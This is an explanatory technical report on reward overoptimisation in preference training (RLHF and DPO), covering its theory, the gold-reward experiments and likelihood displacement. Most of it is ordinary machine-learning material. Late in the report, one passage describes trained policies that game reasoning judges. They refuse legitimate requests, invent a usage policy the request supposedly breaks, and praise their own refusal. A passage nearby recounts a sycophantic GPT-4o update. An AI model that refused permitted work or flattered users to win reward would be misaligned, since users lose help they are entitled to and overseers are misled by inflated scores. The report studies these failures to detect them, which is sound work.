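# Reward overoptimisation in preference training, and adding a supervised loss to DPO as a remedy

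## How a language model is trained on preferences

Developers train language models on human preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They collect people's choices between answers, estimate a score from those choices, and train the model to earn a high score. The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that people actually want. Because the estimate is imperfect, training too hard to raise the score can leave the true reward flat or falling while the proxy still climbs. This failure is called reward overoptimisation. One remedy is to add the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning to the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used way of training on preferences. Liu, Lu and colleagues derived this remedy in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024).

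Both losses rest on theory that partly predates language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the field to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. The most important part here is a model of how people choose between two options.

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed this way, as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, is called a policy.

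*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that is used throughout this report. A student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment and is given two possible answers. The first, the "polite answer", recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and drafts the message. The second, the "curt answer", tells the student to say they've been busy and adds that professors have to deal with it.

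### Supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining on a vast collection of documents gives a model general knowledge but no reliable habit of following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers gather prompts with good responses, from human experts or sometimes from a stronger model, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The SFT loss on one response is its negative log-probability, which splits into a sum over tokens:

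SFT loss = −log π(y|x) = −Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the polite answer were three tokens long and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of the answer would be their product, 0.08, and the loss would be 2.53, using natural logarithms. Most of the loss comes from the second token, so training can reduce it most by raising that token's probability. Many papers call this loss the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss.

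SFT trains the policy to imitate demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues show that minimising the average SFT loss amounts to bringing the policy as close as possible to the distribution that produced them. The curt answer does not appear in the loss. Raising the probability of the polite answer must lower the total probability of the other responses, since probabilities sum to one, but the loss does not determine which of them become less likely.

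The model that comes out of SFT normally becomes the starting point for preference training. In that role it is the reference policy, π_ref.

### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). Here the polite answer is the chosen one. Such pairs are most useful where no program can check the answer. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward directly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 that way. Zeng and colleagues note that DeepSeek still used supervised and preference-based training in the final stages, because a version trained only on rule-based rewards mixed languages and wrote poorly.

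Later work took the training recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT as its template. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 33,000 for training the reward model and 31,000 for the final optimisation. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so collecting comparisons takes fairly little labelling effort.

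To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), a single number, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers response a to response b at

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the polite answer has a reward of 2 and the curt one a reward of 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 0.73, so about 73 labellers in 100 should pick the polite answer. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks the polite answer.

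The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a simple model of how a labeller chooses between two answers. The labeller perceives each answer's reward plus some random noise, and picks the answer with the larger total. If the noise on each answer is independent and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, this model gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Researchers used choice models of this family to study perception and urban transport long before applying them to chatbots.

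The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 101 predict the same choices as 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons can determine a reward's absolute level. The level can even shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing the predictions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the level by convention, shifting their rewards so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

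Real labels are noisy. In the InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is close to the 73% above only by coincidence. If every pair had the same gap and labellers chose independently, this rate would mean that about 84% of them favoured the better answer, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6.

The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, but a group's majority preferences may not be, even when each member's are. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers, from best to worst, as 3-1-2, 2-3-1 and 1-2-3. By two votes to one, answer 1 beats answer 2, answer 2 beats answer 3, and answer 3 beats answer 1. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Some methods don't use the Bradley-Terry model, but DPO and the two-stage method below both depend on it.

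### The two-stage method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its standard form, fits a reward and then optimises the policy against it.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output one number instead of token probabilities. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward under which the labellers' actual choices are most probable. For each pair the loss is

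−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If 73 of 100 labellers chose the polite answer, the best fit for that pair is a reward gap of 1. If the data hold a single comparison and the polite answer won it, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. Preference datasets often hold only one judgement per pair. In that case, only the reward model's limited flexibility or the point at which training stops keeps the fitted gap finite.

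In the second stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. In their main models they also added a term that raised the likelihood of pretraining text, because scores on public benchmarks fell without it. Pairing a preference objective with a likelihood term is therefore not new, though the combined DPO and supervised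 loss applies the term to responses, usually the chosen ones.

The objective has an exact solution, and both DPO and the combined loss depend on it:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalising constant, the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of r − β log(π/π_ref), which equals −β times its average of log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β))). Putting Z(x) in turns this into

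β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r)

The first part does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r is the best policy.

In a simplified version of the email example, there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. If the polite answer has a reward of 2, the other has a reward of 1, and β = 1, the optimal policy gives the polite answer a probability of 73%. This policy scores 1.62 on the objective, compared with 1.50 for the reference policy and 1.31 for always answering politely. Always answering politely earns the most reward, but its KL penalty outweighs the gain. The optimal probability of the polite answer falls to 52% at β = 10 and rises above 99.99% at β = 0.1. A small β therefore turns a modest difference in estimated reward into near-certainty, even if the estimate is wrong.

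### Direct preference optimisation

Developers cannot simply compute π_r, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Llama 3 uses, there are more than 10^510 responses of a hundred tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, found a way round the sum. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

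r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The troublesome constant is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss, and training the policy π directly in place of π_r, yields the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

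The implicit reward of a response is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The margin, m, is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss is −log σ(m). Training starts at the reference policy, where both log-ratios are zero, so m = 0 and the loss is 0.69.

In an invented example, β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives the polite answer a log-probability of −40 and the curt one −30. After some training, the log-probabilities are −38 and −33. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47. The curt answer is still about 150 times as probable as the polite one, because a positive margin means only that the polite answer has become more probable relative to the curt one than it was under the reference policy. If the log-probabilities had instead gone to −45 and −40, both answers would have become less probable,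 but the margin and the loss would be the same.

Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected response, with a weight of β · σ(−m). The weight shrinks as the margin m grows, so pairs with a large positive margin contribute little to the update.

DPO is simpler to run than RLHF and uses less memory, because it needs no separate reward model and generates no responses during training. However, its loss involves only the responses in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case, which we can apply to the email by adding a third answer that advises the student to ignore the professor. The reference policy gives the polite and curt answers a probability of one half each and the third answer zero, and the data contain one comparison, which prefers polite to curt. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the curt answer's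 probability is zero, and it is the same whether the polite and third answers split the probability 60 to 40 or 100 to 0. In RLHF, the KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that gave the third answer some probability. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the reference policy gives the third answer 10%, and the DPO loss still does not determine its final probability. The algebra that leads to DPO is correct, but the two methods are not equivalent, since every solution of the two-stage problem minimises the DPO loss but not every policy that minimises the DPO loss solves the two-stage problem.

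### Coverage and pessimism

The third answer shows a problem of coverage, which is how well the preference data represent a given policy's responses. Coverage depends on both the dataset and the policy, so the single comparison above covers a policy that always answers politely but not one that often advises ignoring the email.

Pessimism means assuming a low reward where the data leave the reward uncertain. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) give the example of two responses, one of which has a very slightly higher but far more uncertain estimated reward. A pessimistic method picks the response with the more certain reward, while standard RLHF and DPO pick the uncertain one because they treat the estimated reward as the true reward.

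## Recognising overoptimisation against a separate reward model

Training against a reward model moves the policy towards responses for which the estimated reward is least reliable. Developers usually fit a reward model to comparisons between pairs of responses from the reference policy or similar models. Its scores are fairly accurate for responses like these, but for others they are extrapolations that can be too high or too low. Optimisation makes overrated responses more probable and underrated ones less probable, so the reward model's errors on the policy's output are mostly overestimates.

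*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better. This helps with the student's email at first, because a drafted reply is more useful than a one-line tip. But the proxy reward keeps rising as the draft grows to three pages, past the point where extra length is useful.

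Random noise in the reward model would do less damage. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 above the mean on the proxy then has a true reward that is, on average, 1 above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but picking higher-scoring responses still raises the true reward on average. Noise of this kind cannot explain why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation outside the training data.

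In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert points out that overoptimisation differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward on new prompts too. Detecting overoptimisation therefore requires a second measure of quality, because checking the proxy reward on held-out prompts won't reveal it.

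### The gold-reward experiment

Human judgement is the obvious second measure, but it is expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They kept back a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

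They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes the answer. Selection still changes the distribution of answers, and its KL divergence from the reference policy has a simple formula:

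KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

With both methods the gold reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two short formulas fitted the curves:

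Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, a governs how fast the gold reward rises, and b governs how soon errors offset that rise. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where its predictions held. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably does not hold at the very start of training.

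Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, a − 2b·d = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the gain there is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b·log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and the gain there is b·exp(a/b − 1). The table gives these values for illustrative coefficients, with rewards measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Method | a | b | d at peak | KL at peak | Gain at peak |
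|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, larger proxy | 0.5 | 0.15 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.55 |

In the best-of-n row, the gain peaks at 0.60 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.40 by n = 60,000. The last row imitates a change to a larger reward model by cutting the coefficient b by a quarter. Gao and colleagues found that, for reinforcement learning, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while the coefficient a hardly varied. The cut moves the peak from 20 nats to 106, so a KL limit that suited one reward model may not suit another.

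More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL.

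Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to get the same amount of optimisation, so KL values are only comparable within one method.

Average scores hide erratic results on individual prompts. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. A handful of prompts is therefore not enough to judge a run, and a gold reward model can also be wrong.

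The basic pattern also appears in other settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduced it with open models, though with best-of-n it was clear only after the researchers added 25% label noise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

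Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent version of the experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and their proxies were judges of up to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict the gold judge's scores from 0 to 9. When the proxies scored responses without reasoning first, the policies' proxy reward again kept rising while their gold score began to drop.

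### The KL penalty and early stopping

The usual defence is a KL penalty, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it did no better than stopping early. Across several penalty strengths, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, measured by KL. A penalised run levelled off at some KL, but an unpenalised run stopped at the same KL had the same gold reward. The penalised policy had a higher proxy reward at that point, so the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was larger.

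In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao (posting as leogao) was less confident in this result than in the others. It had not appeared with some other hyperparameter settings, although it had appeared in other environments.

Later evidence on whether a KL penalty helps is mixed. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared policies built on Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. On harmlessness prompts, the policy trained with their own reward model beat one trained with a standard reward model 63.6% of the time and lost 7.6%. When the standard run included a KL penalty, their policy won 34.9% and lost 28.4%, so the penalty had helped the standard policy a great deal. On helpfulness prompts, adding the penalty to the standard run raised their policy's win rate from 58.5% to 64.4%, so it had apparently hurt the standard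 policy. Both results are compatible with the early-stopping view, in which a penalty helps a run that would otherwise go too far and limits one that could still improve.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the penalty slows training and that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a learned model or a language-model judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues used language-model judges but left the penalty out by default because it had not improved their results.

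A KL penalty can even lower accuracy. In one experiment on training with verifiable rewards, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy's mix of right and wrong answers among those accepted, which helps only if training without the penalty would have led to a worse mix.

In RLHF, β is mostly a convenient way to control how far the policy moves from the reference model, but its value doesn't show how far the policy can move before it overoptimises the reward.

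### How data limits the useful KL

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how much more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument assumes a simplified world in which every possible response has a true reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all responses are admissible answers. The developer has M comparisons, and the policy may diverge by at most K nats from a reference policy that is independent of the rewards.

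Two limits apply to any policy in this world. Moving K nats away can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), however good the information. The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Combining the two gives

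gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this bound, including when the labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model. They advise letting K grow in proportion to log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The formula only levels off, though, so it describes the best gain the data can support, not the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

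The gain grows slowly with more data. With full overlap between prompts (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. The square root of the ratio between those two values is 1.4, so 500 times as many comparisons produce about 1.4 times the gain. The proportional improvement is larger when prompts have less in common, because the small dataset was nearly useless. At p = 0.01, the upper bound grows by a factor of about 1.8.

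To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama-Nemotron family as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward it could reach on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They tried both best-of-n and reweighting the same responses by exp(r/β), which approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

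For the 0.6-billion proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain. A curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%, so both are clearly wrong. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. The two logarithmic forms were statistically distinguishable only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, where √log M fit better. Because the fits had a free intercept, they support the shape of the curve but not the exact factor of 1.4.

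This study did not train a policy. It used best-of-n and reweighting, which only choose among responses the reference policy already produces and use KL very efficiently. Gao and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently, so it would be a mistake to stop a PPO run at 12.6 nats just because log M is 12.6 for 300,000 comparisons. The law is more useful for deciding whether to pay for more labels. Doubling the dataset should improve an overoptimised run only modestly.

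### What to plot and when to stop

The most informative chart plots both the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality against d. KL is easy to estimate during training from a sample of the current policy's responses. Both measures should use the same large set of held-out prompts; Liu, Yu and colleagues used 1,000.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a typical bad run on medical questions, in which a grader applying a list of criteria supplied the proxy reward. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. More than half of the training was wasted, and this could not be seen from the proxy curve.

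In that run, the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The sign of overoptimisation is a gold score that has started to fall, or has been flat for some time, while the proxy score keeps rising. A gap alone is no reason to stop training, because ordinary noise in the reward model produces one even while the policy is still improving.

In practice this means saving checkpoints regularly, training a little past the apparent peak to confirm it, and then going back to the best checkpoint. When the curve is too noisy to locate the peak, an earlier checkpoint is safer than a later one. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, a policy at x times the peak distance keeps a fraction x(1 − log x) of the peak gain, whatever a and b are. It keeps 85% of the gain at half the peak distance, but only 61% at twice that distance. The peak has to be found again after any change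 to the reward model, its data or the training method.

Outside an experiment there is no gold reward, and every substitute has weaknesses. One option is to split the preference data. Lambert describes how Anthropic trained two 52-billion-parameter reward models on separate halves, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. If the score from the model used in training rises and the other doesn't, the policy is exploiting quirks of one reward model. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues with full overlap, halving a set of 300,000 comparisons lowers the achievable gain by only about 3%. But both halves come from the same labellers, so if the labellers all overrate long answers, both scores will rise together.

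A stronger language model can serve as the second judge, but the policy may learn to exploit its blind spots too. When Liu, Yu and colleagues replaced their simple proxy judges with ones that reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose and stayed high because the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored these answers highly even though the researchers had explicitly instructed it to guard against such tricks. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where one 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem, so people should read a sample from every checkpoint that is a candidate for release, especially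 when the scores are surprisingly good.

Some warning signs can be measured without a second judge. Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the policy's gradient was correlated with the reward model's accuracy, and in one run on school mathematics the gradient norm rose just as the true reward collapsed. Most training software already logs the gradient norm. Miao and colleagues designed a reward model with a compressed internal representation of each response, in which exploitative responses appear as outliers from those of the supervised model. The share of outliers tracks the severity of overoptimisation, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues didn't see the same effect in standard reward models, so using this monitor requires training a reward model of their design.

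General measures of quality can also miss a specific fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the other rewards. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new model. Some expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI's deployment checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. Developers who suspect that their reward model overrates something specific, such as length, flattery or refusals, can measure it directly and plot it beside the reward.

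## Recognising overoptimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it overoptimises in much the same way as RLHF. Training fits the policy's implicit reward to a finite set of comparisons, so the implicit reward, like a reward model's score, is an extrapolation for responses unlike those in the data. Developers using RLHF can test the reward model before they optimise against it, but DPO fits the reward and changes the policy in the same step. Any error in the implicit reward therefore immediately changes what the policy produces.

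### Why the loss leaves so much open

The email example showed that the DPO loss may not determine the probability of an answer that is missing from the data. Rafailov and colleagues generalise this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Each comparison enters the loss as a single number, the difference between two log-ratios. Their dataset of 92,000 comparisons therefore places at most 92,000 constraints on the policy, far fewer than the number of possible responses. Many policies meet these constraints equally well, and some put most of their probability on responses that are not in the dataset.

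Conflicting labels also leave the answers' absolute probabilities undetermined. Suppose two labellers disagree about whether the polite or the curt answer is better, and the reference policy gives both the same probability. The best fit is then a margin of zero. A policy that gives each answer 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives each answer 1% and puts the remaining 98% on other responses.

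Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with a single preference pair. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings were noisy, as one would expect if the loss has many equally good solutions.

DPO comes from an objective with a KL penalty, so one might expect β to keep the policy close to the reference. The reason it often doesn't appears in the work of Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Near the start of training, when the margin m is small, the DPO loss is approximately

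0.69 − m/2 + m²/8

The middle term favours a larger margin, and the squared term limits it. If the pairs were fresh samples from the current policy, the squared term would have the same average gradient as a KL penalty, up to a constant. But the pairs in a fixed dataset come from the reference policy or some other model, so the gradients stop matching as the policy drifts. The squared term also stays the same when both responses in a pair lose equal amounts of log-probability.

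Nguyen and colleagues checked this in a toy problem with four possible answers. With a large β, the gradient of the squared term pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL gradient. With a small β, the agreement quickly fell and could become negative. Reducing the squared term would then push the policy further from the reference.

### Win rate against KL divergence

The implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own responses, equals β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, by the definition of KL. This proxy therefore increases as the policy moves away from the reference model, whether or not its responses improve. A plot of judged quality against KL is the DPO counterpart of the gold reward plots in the previous section.

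Rafailov and colleagues made such plots for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on the 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO with IPO, whose loss is (m − 1)², and SLiC, whose loss falls to zero once the margin reaches 1. They ran each method with seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

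For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first 25% of the epoch and then got worse. No pair had appeared twice by that point, so repeated passes over the data cannot explain the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from the reference model and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to it. IPO reached lower KL than DPO at the same β and overoptimised less. Penalising length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so longer answers explained only part of the overoptimisation.

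The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, with win rate in place of gold reward, had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as their curve and has the same form as the formula for best-of-n. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate as d increases, but they do not show which formula is right, so using a fitted curve to predict win rates far beyond the measured checkpoints would be risky.

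These were old and fairly weak models, but later work found the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined as KL kept growing. Neither study tested models above 7 billion parameters. Since larger models were less prone to overoptimisation in the Pythia experiments, the peak may come later in a much larger model, but it could still come within the first epoch.

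### Likelihood displacement

DPO often makes the chosen responses less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset. The same test works for a single pair. The earlier invented example in which both answers lost probability meets it, because the margin improved while the polite answer became about 150 times less probable.

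When the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment small enough to show which responses gain it. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in a single token whether it agreed. After an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained the model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of answers. The table gives the probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

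| Model | Preference trained | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | None notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | None notable |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | None notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

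The drops range from 0.21 to 0.96. In every row, variants of the chosen token, such as the same word in lower case or with a space in front, also gained, which is harmless. But when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning gained too, so training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could make it answer "Yes".

Displacement occurred here with one pair of single-token answers, and also in models that had skipped the initial supervised stage. It therefore does not require any of the causes given in earlier papers, which were limited model capacity, interactions among many examples or tokens, and the supervised stage.

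This happens because of how a language model computes probabilities. At each position, the network produces a vector called the hidden embedding. Every token has its own vector, called the unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. The model exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never". This also raises the score of any other token whose unembedding points in that direction.

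Suppose, to simplify, that unembeddings are single numbers running from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is also the direction towards "Yes". If the hidden embedding moves by 1 in that direction, the scores of "Never" and "No" fall by 2 and 1, and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. Probabilities of 5% for "Never", 85% for "No" and 10% for "Yes" then become 1%, 53% and 46%. The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has risen far more.

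Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one pair of single-token responses. The chosen token loses more probability when its unembedding is closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other probable tokens are aligned with the difference between those two unembeddings.

### Finding the pairs responsible

In longer responses the hidden embeddings differ from position to position, and their similarity matters too. Razin and colleagues turned this result into a score for preference pairs, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let h(x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) be the hidden embedding from which the model predicts token k of a response. Adding these vectors over all the tokens of a response gives one vector for the chosen response, H_w, and one for the rejected response, H_l:

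H = Σₖ h(x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two vectors and the second is the squared length of H_w. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. If H_w is (3, 1) and H_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H_l is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the pair should cause less displacement.

To test the CHES score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model on each subset separately. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always caused more displacement, in every model. Training on the highest-scoring pairs sharply lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised it. The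 number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had proposed as a predictor, did not predict displacement, and neither did the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings.

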